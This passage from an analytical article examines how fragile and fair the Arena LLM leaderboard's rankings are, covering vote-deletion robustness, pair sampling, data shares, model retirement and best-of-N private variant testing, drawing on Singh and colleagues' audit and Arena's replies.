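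Changing the leader took 2 deletions with every battle included, 38 after the researchers removed all battles involving the second-placed model, and 63 after they removed those involving the second to fifth models. The basketball result also suggests that narrow gaps make the leader easy to change, because careless voters can't affect a basketball score.

### What confidence intervals already showed

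In the headline result, the top two models were nearly tied, so nobody should have relied on their order in the first place. Arena publishes confidence intervals to warn readers about this. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 trials, the leader stayed first in 77% of them. A random deletion of that size typically moves the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error, so the gap must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. When they deleted 0.1% of the votes, the leader stayed first in 97% of the trials, which implies nearly the same gap.

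A lead usually has to be about two standard errors to count as statistically significant, and this one was nearly 30 times too small. If each model had been in 3,000 battles with a clear winner, the lead would have been about half a point. A new sample of votes would have been almost equally likely to put either model first.

Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ranks based on confidence intervals. Under this rule, a model ranks below another only if its whole interval lies below the other's, so several models can share first place. Deleting 29 votes from the human Arena data added another model to those sharing first place. In the search data, 25 deletions changed which models shared first place, fewer than the 61 needed to change the leader. A small shift can still change this group when a model's interval almost overlaps the leader's.

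The study adds information when a lead is statistically significant. Suppose two models meet only each other, and one leads by just enough wins for a 95% confidence interval to exclude a tie. With N battles, that lead is about 1.96 × √N wins, and deleting that many of the leader's wins ties the two models.

| Battles | Smallest significant lead in wins | Share of votes to delete |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 196 | 2.0% |
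| 100,000 | 620 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,960 | 0.2% |

All three leads are equally significant, but the larger the data set, the smaller the share of votes that would have to be deleted to reverse the lead. In slides for a conference talk, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if deleting less than 1% of the data changes it. The lead after 10,000 battles passes that test, and the other two fail.

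Failing the test matters most when the votes aren't a random sample of what users will ask and prefer later. The abstract for a 2026 ICML keynote on the study argues that the small departures from random sampling researchers often accept are risky if a tiny part of the data determines the result.

Random mistakes are unlikely to remove such a lead, because they don't all favour the same model. Outside the human Arena chat data, deleting 1% of the votes at random never changed the leader in 100 trials. A consistent bias in one direction, such as the two that Arena found in the battles it created from ordinary chats, is more dangerous because collecting more votes doesn't remove it. The number of deletions needed to change the order gives a rough idea of how small a bias could change it.

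### Good ranks with poor scores

In the two-vote example, the order changed although the scores barely moved. Rankings can also be nearly right when the scores are far off. Kargi and Salinas used eight AI judges to rate 55 models from Arena and compared the results with ratings from human votes. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.98, but the scores were off by 28 to 63 points on average, depending on the judge. The AI judges' ratings were too spread out, with strong models too high and weak ones too low.

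Kargi and Salinas attribute much of this error to the ordinary fit counting every win equally, even though a judge that scores two answers 9 and 8 is less certain than one that scores them 8 and 2. When they instead converted the difference between the scores into a probability of winning and used that in the fit, the average error fell to 17.9 points.

Huang and colleagues similarly recommend letting human voters say how confident they are in each choice. A hesitant vote for Vicuna-13B would then count for less than a confident one. This wouldn't help when a confident voter clicks the wrong button by mistake, and it would add a step to every vote on a site that depends on volunteers.

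## How often models are shown and when they are retired

Arena chooses which two models a visitor compares in each battle, so it controls how many votes go into a model's rating, which opponents the model faces and when it stops appearing. Its rules for these choices have changed several times.

### Choosing the next pair

If the goal is an accurate ranking, the best battle to arrange is the one that will reduce uncertainty most. In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. The site picks a pair of models, a, with a probability proportional to

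√(Σ(a) / n(a)) − √(Σ(a) / (n(a) + 1)),

where n(a) is the number of battles the pair has already had and Σ(a) is the estimated variance of its results. The difference shows how much one more battle would narrow the confidence interval for the pair's win rate. If two pairs have equally variable results, a pair with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to come up as a pair with 400.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 213,576 real votes and drew simulated votes from it. Random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win matrix to a set precision, 54% more than the 4,400 needed with the formula. Estimating the models' scores took 17,200 votes with random pairing and 16,400 with the formula, a difference of only 5%. A leaderboard that publishes scores therefore needs only slightly more votes if it chooses pairs at random.

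It isn't clear how long Arena used the formula, or whether it used it at all after 2024. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had seen no evidence of it on the leaderboard at the time. They described a different system, which favoured new models and those in the top ten. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models on Arena.

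Under LMArena's September 2025 *Leaderboard Policy*, a public model's chance of appearing rose with its score and with the width of its confidence interval. Arena's April 2026 policy describes the chances as "typically uniform", with adjustments such as extra battles for new or leading models. Neither policy gives numbers, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often a particular model should appear. By contrast, an early policy (LMSYS, 2024) listed model selection among the things LMSYS made public so that others could reproduce its analysis.

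### Unreleased opponents

Arena's rule that at least 20% of battles must be between public models only weakly limits how often public models face unreleased ones. If the other 80% each paired a public model with an unreleased one, public models would make 120 appearances in every 100 battles, 80 of them against unreleased opponents. Two thirds of an average public model's battles would then be against models that its developer and the public know nothing about.

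Some battles from private tests count towards public scores. If a developer releases a model after a private test, Arena adds its score to the leaderboard under the official name. The score can be based on votes from the private test, and Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Each battle is used to calculate both models' scores, so a fit that includes those votes when rating the new model also includes them when rating its opponents.

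It is unclear from the documents whether battles against variants that are never released affect other models' scores. In August 2025, Arena wrote in its changelog that battles against models missing from the leaderboard, such as retired ones, help reduce the variance of the scores, and that it would now include these battles in its vote totals. The wording would also cover abandoned variants, but the entry doesn't mention them. Outsiders can't check, because Singh and colleagues found that Arena removes private battles from the data sets it releases.

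If votes involving abandoned variants count, those variants remain in the pool as invisible opponents, and a group of similar variants could influence the fit in the same way as near-copies. If these votes don't count, most of a public model's battles could do nothing to narrow its confidence interval.

### Measured rates

Arena doesn't publish its sampling rates, so Singh and colleagues measured them. From January to March 2025 they ran a script that took part in 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The script began each battle by asking both models who they were. The answers often revealed which company had made a code-named model, and Arena discarded the votes because of the question. These battles were part of a larger audit of about 2 million battles, 243 public models and 42 developers.

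For each developer, the researchers reported the highest share of a day's battles that any one of its models reached. They left out days with fewer than 100 battles.

| Developer | Model with the highest rate | Battles that day | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "enigma" (code name) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | "anonymous-test" (code name) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
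| Meta | "gaia" (code name) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | 24 of 182 | 13.2% |
| Allen AI | Tulu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | "margherita-plain" (code name) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

These figures are rough. A rate of 34 in 100 has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and a developer's best day may be high partly by chance. Using the best day also favours developers with many models, because they have more chances of a high reading. Google had more than 20 models in the sample, and Reka had one.

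However, chance can't explain a tenfold difference. If a site showed 60 models equally often, each would appear in 2 of every 60 battles, or 3.3%. The researchers saw about that many public text models over the three months, though not all at once. Reka and Allen AI therefore got close to an equal share on their best days, so the rates that need explaining are the high ones.

Novelty explains some of the peaks. GPT-4.5 reached its peak the day after its release. Claude 3 Opus, also from a large company but almost a year old by then, peaked at 1.7%, lower than either Tulu model from Allen AI. The table of peaks doesn't compare models of the same age and score, so it isn't a fair test of whether Arena favours large companies.

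Google's peak has a different explanation, because "enigma" was a private test model. On the same day, 31 January, a second code-named Google model, "goblin", appeared in 36 of the 152 battles. If the two never faced each other, as Arena's current rules require, 58% of that day's battles included one of them. One company's private tests can make up much of the site's traffic, at least for a day.

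### Shares of the data

Over the longer period of the audit, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google's 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley.

The researchers also divided the models by licence. Proprietary models are available only through their developers' services. Anyone can download open-weight and open-source models, but open-weight licences restrict how the models are used, while open-source licences allow almost any use.

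| Type of model | Models | Share of data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

In its reply, Arena disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. It put their share at 40.9% and said the lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The audit's shares for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. By either count, open models received about 40% of the data although they made up half of the models.

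Arena also explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve visitors' experience. The largest companies often have several of the best models, so they benefit most. This is a reasonable way to run a free website. Extra battles between leading models also help the ranking, because their ratings are so close, while extra battles between a leading model and a weak one mostly confirm that the leading model is stronger, which is already known.

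The audit recommends that Arena return to its 2024 formula, so that a developer's size and visitors' enjoyment no longer affect which models are shown. Uniform sampling, which Arena now says is typical, would serve the same purpose if the adjustments to it were small. Returning to the formula would do little to make the scores more precise, since it beat random pairing by only 5%.

### How exposure affects a score

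A model that appears in ten times as many battles has a confidence interval about a third as wide. Singh and colleagues give a standard error of about 347 / √n points after n battles against equally strong opponents. The 95% margin is therefore about 22 points after 1,000 battles, 12 after 3,000 and 7 after 10,000.

On a site that counts 5,000 votes a day, a model with a sampling rate of 34% reaches 3,000 battles in less than two days. At 3.3%, it takes 18 days. The delay matters to developers because most of the publicity for a new model comes in its first week.

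When ranks are based on confidence intervals, a wide interval can improve a model's rank. For example, if the leader has a margin of ±5 points and a model 20 points behind it has a margin of ±22, their intervals overlap and they share first place. If more battles cut the second model's margin to ±7, it drops to second, although neither score has changed.

Uneven sampling also changes the mix of opponents each model faces. Arena's reweighting can correct for this as long as every pair of models has some chance of being matched.

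Reweighting is less effective against a bias that arises when a model's score affects how often it appears, as it did under the September 2025 policy. For example, many new models might each have 1,000 votes, with half rated 9 points too high by luck and half 9 points too low. If the site then gives 3,000 more battles to each of the ones that look good and none to the others, the overrated models' errors shrink to about 2 points, but the underrated models stay 9 points too low. On average, the new models end up more than 3 points too low.

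The real policy was much milder, since models with low scores still appeared, but less often. In its changelog, Arena describes weights based on how often each pair has met. Those weights wouldn't remove this bias, because they leave each pair's average result unchanged. For the win matrix, Chiang and colleagues instead divide each result by the probability of drawing that pair at that moment, which does remove it. Whether Arena's scores are unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set", as it claims, therefore depends on which kind of weight it uses.

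### Training on what visitors ask

Battles also give developers data. When a company hosts its own model, Arena sends it the visitor's prompt, so the company can collect every prompt its model answers. Singh and colleagues report that developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older set of rules, the data Arena shared on request included the model's answers, but Arena could hide the opponent's name.

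A provider with more variants on the site receives a larger share of the prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues tested how much such data could help. They trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics and code. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from difficult Arena prompts. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

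| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. The model closed a rating gap of about 205 points to Llama, and most of the gain came from the first 30% of Arena data. Its MMLU score didn't improve, which suggests that it had become better at the kind of prompt found on Arena rather than more knowledgeable.

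Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain 112% on Arena itself. This objection is correct about the *size* of the effect. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But most of the models behind that correlation weren't trained for this experiment's purpose, and the correlation might be weaker for models trained on Arena data. AI judges also tend to exaggerate the gaps between models, as Kargi and Salinas found.

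Arena battles include answers from models much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model. If the training examples used those answers, some of the gain may have come from imitating them, which a developer that receives only prompts couldn't do in the same way. On the other hand, the researchers didn't try to find the best mixture or settings, and a large company would have far more data.

The direction of the effect is easier to believe because some Arena prompts recur, so one month's prompts partly predict the next month's. Among 197,217 single-turn prompts sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Including prompts with almost the same meaning raised the figure to 9%.

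In July 2025, Arena reduced the value of such a preview by strengthening its filter for repeated prompts, which keeps only a limited number of votes on each of the most common ones. The filter doesn't affect prompts that are only similar in topic or style. Training on real questions may make a model more useful to the people who ask them, but the comparison between models becomes unfair when some developers have many more of those questions than others.

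### Which models Arena retires

When Arena retires a model, it stops entering it in battles but can keep using its old votes to calculate ratings. According to Singh and colleagues, the policy of late 2024 allowed Arena to retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were two newer models in the same series "and/or" more than three developers offered strictly better models at the same price or less. The researchers pointed out that nobody could check how Arena applied this rule. The rule didn't define a series, the "and/or" left open whether one condition was enough, and many of the models were free to use on Arena.

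Arena's current policy sets no minimum number of votes before a model can be retired. Its example reasons for retirement are that the developer has withdrawn the model, a newer one in the series exists, or several developers offer cheaper and better models. Arena also promises in the policy to publish a list of all retired models, after saying in its reply to the audit that it would mark them more clearly.

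Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 public models as inactive, meaning they averaged 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. The paper describes all 205 as "silently deprecated", but this can't be right, because it also says that 64% of the silently deprecated models were open. That would be 131 models, but the audit included only 124 open models. The rates for each licence suggest that the 205 include some of the 47 listed as retired, and that roughly 170 became inactive without notice.

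The overall retirement rate was 80% for proprietary models and 88% to 89% for the two kinds of open model, a modest difference that could reflect the models' age or strength. The difference in official notice was much larger, as Arena had listed 30% of the proprietary models as retired but only 2.4% of the open-weight ones.

The researchers recommend that Arena retire the weakest 30% of each licence group once the rankings have settled. This would treat the groups equally, but it would also retire some models that are stronger than some kept in another group, even though a model's licence doesn't affect how useful it is as an opponent.

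If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, retiring an AI model would leave the rating gaps between the others unchanged. The audit describes two ways retirement can harm the ratings when that assumption fails or there are too few battles.

### Old votes and new prompts

A retired model keeps the score it earned on the prompts users submitted while it was active, but the mix of prompts changes over time. In the 1.8 million battles that Singh and colleagues collected for this part of the audit, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025.

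To show how retiring a model can affect ratings, the researchers simulated battles between four models on two types of task. In the first 1,000 battles, most prompts were of the first type. Over the next 1,000, the prompts gradually shifted to the second type. The researchers ran the simulation once with all four models present throughout and once with model D retired halfway through.

With the invented win rates, D is weak on the first task and strong on the second, beating B 10% of the time on the first and 80% on the second. When D was retired early, D and A ranked too low, and B and C ranked too high.

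The effect is easy to calculate in a simpler version of the simulation, in which the prompts switch completely at the halfway point, every pair has equal weight and a tie counts as half a win. The average rating is 1000 in both cases.

| Model | Average win rate, first task | Average win rate, second task | Rating if D stays | Rating if D retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 67% | 1040 | 1024 |
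| B | 72% | 40% | 1031 | 1099 |
| C | 53% | 30% | 956 | 1010 |
| D | 27% | 63% | 974 | 867 |

A leads B by 9 points if D stays, but B leads A by 75 if D retires. B gains from the retirement because its nine wins in ten against D on the first task stay in the record, and it avoids the losses it would have had against D on the second.

The ranking with D present, which Singh and her co-authors treat as the true one, is true only as an average of the two periods. On the second task alone, D would come second instead of third, so pooling old and new votes can give the wrong rank to a model that was never retired.

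The simulation shows that the mechanism works, but its numbers don't apply to Arena. In the simulation, D's results against B change by the equivalent of more than 600 points between the two tasks, and almost all the prompts change type. Arena's shift towards other languages involved about 20% of its prompts. If a retired model were 100 points weaker in those languages than in English, the new mix would have lowered its score by about 20 points, but its old score doesn't reflect that drop.

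A 20-point error matters near the top of the leaderboard, although few retired models rank there. Chen and colleagues tracked win rates between unchanged models and found no overall trend from January to August 2024, which is also evidence against large distortions. However, opposite changes in individual pairs can cancel out in an average, as they do in the simulation.

### When links between models run out

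In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford Jr. proved that a Bradley-Terry fit is finite and unique if and only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has won at least one battle against the other.

The votes can fail this test in two ways. If no model from one group has ever met a model from the other, the votes determine the rating gaps within each group but not the gap between the groups. Adding 500 points to every model in one group would fit the votes equally well. If the groups have met but one group won every battle between them, moving the groups further apart always improves the fit, so the estimated gap grows without limit.

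Arena doesn't replace all its models at once. If it did, retirement could cause the first kind of failure, because the old and new models would have no battles in common. In spring 2025, 38 models were still active by the audit's count. New models could battle those 38, which had already battled many of the retired ones. Singh and colleagues warn that Arena's network of battles could become disconnected, but they don't show that it has.

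The old and new pools are more likely to be weakly linked than not linked at all. Suppose only one model connects them, with 1,000 battles against each pool. Even if the ratings within each pool were known perfectly, the gap between the pools would have a margin of error of about 30 points. A change in the linking model's performance, perhaps because the prompts have changed, would also shift every old model's rating relative to every new one's.

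The second simulation in the audit shows that a sparse network can produce a wrong ranking. It has seven models with true ratings from 1000 to 1450 and a total of 2,000 battles. The fit ranked the models correctly when they could all meet, but it put the four weakest in the wrong order when each model could meet only some of the others.

Part of the reason is that errors add up along a chain. With seven evenly matched models and 2,000 battles spread over all 21 pairs, the estimated gap between any two models has a standard error of about 19 points. If the same number of battles covers only six pairs, which link the models in a single line, the standard error is still about 19 points between neighbours but rises to about 47 points between the two ends. Four models in this simulation lie within 200 points of one another, so errors of that size can easily change their order.

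Arena has millions of votes and many parallel chains, so its errors of this type must be far smaller. They will be largest between models from different years, such as a 2023 chatbot and a current leader. The two have probably never been compared directly, and every chain between them passes through several generations of models. Arena could strengthen these links with little effort by occasionally bringing back a few old models, as LMSYS did with the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

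### Changes in which votes count

A score can also move because Arena changes which votes it uses to calculate scores. The largest recent change came in May 2026, when Arena began including votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles.

Arena added two terms to the fit to correct the biases in these votes. In simplified form, the log-odds that the left answer wins become

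strength of left model − strength of right model + b + c × s.

Here b is the advantage of the left position in a converted chat, and s is 1 if only the left model comes from the company whose model handled the earlier conversation, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates b, c and the strengths from the votes.

The position bias is less serious than the advantage for models from the same company. If the site assigns the sides at random, every model benefits from the position bias equally often, and leaving it uncorrected would mainly narrow the gaps between ratings. The same-company advantage doesn't cancel out, because it helps the companies whose models people already choose for chats. A single value of c is also right only if the advantage is equally large for every company. If it were 30 points for one company and 10 for another, a value in between would take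 too little from the first and too much from the second.

These terms can't correct for the harder prompts and extra coding in converted chats, so a model that is good at those will score higher. Whether the higher score is more accurate depends on which users the leaderboard should represent.

On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on the code, vision, document and search leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July. The model had joined those leaderboards between 10 and 15 June, so its June votes there no longer counted. The changelog doesn't list the text leaderboard among those affected or give a reason for the change. Discarding early votes would make sense if the model behind the name had changed, but readers can't tell whether it had.

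The changelog contains many smaller changes to the votes and the way Arena uses them:

| Date | Leaderboard | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Arena scores generally | Discards votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, less than 4% of the total |
| August 2025 | Search | Stops adjusting for the style of answers by default |
| September 2025 | Arena scores generally | Discards votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns |
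| October 2025 | Coding category | Removes prompts that only looked like code |
| March 2026 | Video | Accepts new votes only from the person who wrote the prompt |
| August 2026 | Text-to-image | Rates two Cosmos 3 models on their native service instead of an outside host |
| October 2026 | Images | Adds image battles from agent mode |

Arena also applies some of these changes to old votes. When it tightened its definition of coding prompts in October 2025, it applied the new rule to all its past data. A model retired a year earlier could therefore get a new coding score without any new battles.

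## Private testing and publishing only the best variant

Arena decides which battles take place, but a developer can enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, wait for the votes and release only the version with the highest score. These versions are called private variants, and testing N of them to publish only the best is called best-of-N selection.

The winning variant's score tends to be high because the variant is probably one of the better ones and probably also benefited from chance in the votes. New votes correct for chance but don't remove the difference in quality, so we need to know how much of the gain comes from each.

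### The luckiest of 50 identical variants

Suppose a developer enters the same model 50 times under different code names, and each copy gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each score then has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the developer publishes the copy with the highest score, that score will be about 14 points too high on average, which is equivalent to 62 more wins than the expected 1,500.

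The expected excess is

e(N) × 347 / √n,

where n is the number of votes for each variant and 347 / √n is the standard error. The factor e(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

| Identical variants | e(N) | Excess with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
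| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Testing 50 variants instead of 10 increases how far the luckiest variant's rating is too high by less than half if each variant still gets the same number of battles. The excess grows much faster if the variants share a fixed number of battles. When 10 variants split 50,000 battles, each gets 5,000 and the luckiest is rated about 8 points too high. With 50 variants, each gets 1,000 and the luckiest is rated 25 points too high.

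An excess of 14 points is twice the top model's lead over the second-place model in November 2026, so luck of this size can decide first place.

The other models' ratings fall very little. If Arena keeps the private votes, the lucky copy's 62 extra wins are 62 extra losses for its opponents, or less than one each on average if there are 100 opponents. If Arena also keeps the votes on the discarded copies, the opponents' extra wins against those unlucky copies roughly offset the extra losses.

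### Variants that really differ

Real variants usually come from different training runs, data or settings, so some are better than others. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of s points and votes add a standard error of σ. The highest observed score is then on average

e(N) × √(s² + σ²)

points above the variants' true average. Luck accounts for a fraction σ² / (s² + σ²) of this gain, and the rest is real. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the gain divides as follows.

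| Spread of true scores (s) | Total gain | Part due to luck | Part that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| 20 | 47 | 4 | 43 |

As the variants become more different, the total gain grows but the part due to luck shrinks, because a variant that is clearly better than the rest doesn't need luck to finish first. A large gain from private testing is therefore mostly real, but only in the sense that Arena's voters would keep preferring this variant. They might prefer it because it solves their problems or because it flatters them.

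In an appendix to their audit, Singh and colleagues estimate the gain in the case with a spread of 20 points at about 56 points instead of 47. They approximate e(N) as √(2 ln N), which is too high for so few variants. For 50 identical variants, it gives 17.7 points instead of 14.

A bigger problem is that they interpret the entire gain as selection bias and conclude that it would persist even with unlimited votes. With unlimited votes, the chosen variant's score would be correct, and the remaining gain would be the amount by which that variant really beats the average one. The score would mislead only as an estimate of the developer's average variant, which users never encounter.

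### How fast new votes remove the luck

The developer chose the winning variant based on votes cast before the release, so its luck in those votes doesn't carry over to later ones. How its score changes after the release depends on whether Arena keeps the earlier votes in the calculation.

If private and new votes count equally, the excess shrinks in proportion to the private votes' share of the total. With 3,000 of each, half of the excess remains. If only new votes count, the expected excess is zero from the first vote, but the score is imprecise until enough votes arrive. The table continues the example of 50 identical variants.

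| Fresh votes | Excess left if Arena pools all votes | Excess if only fresh votes count | 95% margin from fresh votes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8.6 | 0 | ±15 |
| 3,000 | 7.1 | 0 | ±12 |
| 9,000 | 3.6 | 0 | ±7 |
| 27,000 | 1.4 | 0 | ±4 |

Discarding the 3,000 earlier votes makes the score more accurate here. The typical error is about 8 points with the 2,000 fresh votes alone and about 9 with all 5,000. If the developer had tested only ten variants, there would be less luck to remove, and using all 5,000 votes would be slightly more accurate.

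Under the first rule, the part of a model's rating that is due to luck shrinks slowly if the model gets few battles after its release. A popular new model might collect 27,000 votes within weeks, but one that Arena soon retires could keep most of its excess rating permanently.

### Counting the private variants

In early 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, Singh and colleagues ran a script on Arena that encountered 27 private variants whose responses identified them as Meta's. They found 16 more in about 500 battles collected from Arena's leaderboard for models that can read images.

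| Developer | Private variants, text | Additional variants, vision |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 |

Cohere, where several of the researchers work, entered its variants as part of the study. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

The attributions are based on the models' answers to the script's questions about their identity, and this evidence is stronger for some variants than for others. A variant called "kronus" named Meta or its Llama models 73 times, but the seven of the 27 Meta variants whose names began with "unicorn-engine" did so just 18 times in total, two of them only once each. Amazon's "raspberry" named its developer in 3 of 37 answers.

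A model's answer about its origin can also be wrong. Nvidia's two variants gave answers saying they were built on Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and modify. Arena's experimental routers, which pass prompts on to other models, gave their identity as ChatGPT or a Google model. A few of the 27 could therefore be another company's versions of Llama. The count could also be too low, because the script recorded 14 code-named models that the researchers couldn't attribute to anyone. Singh and her co-authors published the code names and invited companies to correct them.

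They also point to how quickly first place changed hands. A Gemini model took it on 14 November 2024, a version of ChatGPT on 20 November and another Gemini model the next day. They doubt Google could have taken the lead twice in a week without testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but the dates alone don't show how many variants Google tested or how it chose between them.

Knowing how many variants a developer tested isn't enough to work out how much it gained. Llama 4 was a family of models, so some of Meta's 27 variants may not have been competing for the same place on the leaderboard. Others may have been successive drafts, and a company that releases its latest draft regardless of the scores isn't doing best-of-N selection. To work out Meta's gain, the researchers would have needed the scores of its unreleased variants, which they couldn't access.

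### Simulated gains of 50 and 100 points

Singh and colleagues therefore simulated the process by drawing the variants' true scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and keeping the highest. They repeated this 100 times for each number of variants from 1 to 50.

The May 2025 version of the paper gives two conflicting results. In its summary of findings, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in its appendix, the same simulation gives a gain of only 50 points for 20 variants. More variants can't produce a smaller expected gain, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different run.

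The two figures imply very different spreads in the variants' ratings. Gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, while gaining 50 from 20 requires about 27. With the larger spread, the best and worst of ten variants would typically be 200 points apart, and the best would beat the worst 76% of the time, so a developer would hardly need Arena to tell them apart. The smaller spread is easier to believe, but the researchers didn't measure either one.

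In another of the paper's simulations, developer A tests many variants and publishes the best, while developer B submits only one. A's variants are slightly weaker on average. If A's variants average 1200 and B's average 1220, both with a spread of 20 points, the best of ten from A would have a true score of about 1231, so A would rank above B.

Arena's voters do prefer A's published model to B's, so the ranking is right for someone choosing between the two, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which company generally trains better models. The simulation exaggerates B's disadvantage by assuming that B picks its model at random. In practice, B would use other benchmarks and its own tests, which would give it some of the same benefit.

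### The Aya Vision tests

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tried private testing on the real site. They entered Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that can read images, twice under different code names and didn't tell Arena that the two entries were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers stopped at two copies to avoid taking up too much of the volunteers' time.

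Each score had a 95% margin of error of about ±20 points, so two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The test confirms that a developer can gain several places by luck and that the leaderboard's margins of error correctly reflect this luck, but it gives no sign of any further problem.

The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B. Cohere's internal tests had put both among the final candidates, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. In the arena, the two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the margins of error were about as wide as in the first test, identical models would finish at least 38 points apart only slightly more than 1% of the time. Arena's voters probably preferred one version, so the gain from publishing that one would mostly have been real.

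This second test is also the audit's only direct evidence of how much real variants differ. A gap of 38 points between two variants is typical of a spread of about 34 points, including the noise in the votes. But a single pair can't establish the spread precisely, since any spread from about 12 points upwards would be compatible with that gap. The paper also describes the two scores as the extremes of what the models obtained, so the gap may have been narrower at other times.

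### Arena's reply

Arena objected that the simulated gain had nothing to do with its votes, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. This is correct, and the conflicting figures of 50 and 100 points show how much the gain depends on that choice. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note on the simulation, Arena also objects that the researchers drew scores from a normal distribution instead of fitting a Bradley-Terry model to votes. This objection is weaker because the errors in a Bradley-Terry score are close to normal after thousands of votes against evenly matched opponents, so the shortcut makes little difference.

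Arena ran its own simulation of identical variants, based on real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the worked example. Ties could explain the difference, because they make the results vary less. If 40% of votes were ties, the expected gain would fall from 14 points to 11.

The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much luck contributes. Arena describes the effect as negligible in its note, which is fair for someone deciding whether a model is worth using, but not for a developer competing for first place, because 11 points can be more than the leader's margin.

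Arena replied that the paper had left out the confidence intervals for its Aya Vision test with identical models, and that these intervals overlapped. Arena gave the two scores as 1069 and 1054, slightly different from the paper's figures. The later version of the paper includes intervals, and they do overlap, so the test can't support a claim that the same model gets *substantially* different scores. It still supports the narrower claim that a developer can expect to gain a little by entering a model twice and keeping the better result.

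The argument about access is harder to settle. Singh and her co-authors wrote that an unstated policy let a few preferred companies test many variants. They had learned of the practice in November 2024, when they asked Arena why one of Cohere's models appeared so rarely. In response to their claim, Arena said that it had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said large companies submit more because they build more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI.

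Both accounts can be largely true. Arena's rules on private testing were public, but in the same reply it promised to state explicitly in future that every developer may test several variants. Developers could easily have missed a permission that Arena hadn't spelled out. And since Arena admits variants only when it has room, applying the same rule to every developer doesn't guarantee equal access. Outsiders can't check whether Arena favoured anyone without a published record of requests and refusals, which neither side offered.

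Arena and the researchers still disagree about what a leaderboard is for. Arena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model, and that the public benefits when they release it. The researchers see no scientific justification for letting companies hide the scores of the variants they reject.

Arena's argument is convincing for readers choosing a model, because they need an accurate score for the model they can use, however many others the company tried. The researchers' argument is stronger for readers who treat the leaderboard as a contest between companies, as investors and journalists often do. A company that made 27 attempts didn't compete on equal terms with one that made a single attempt, even if both published scores are accurate.

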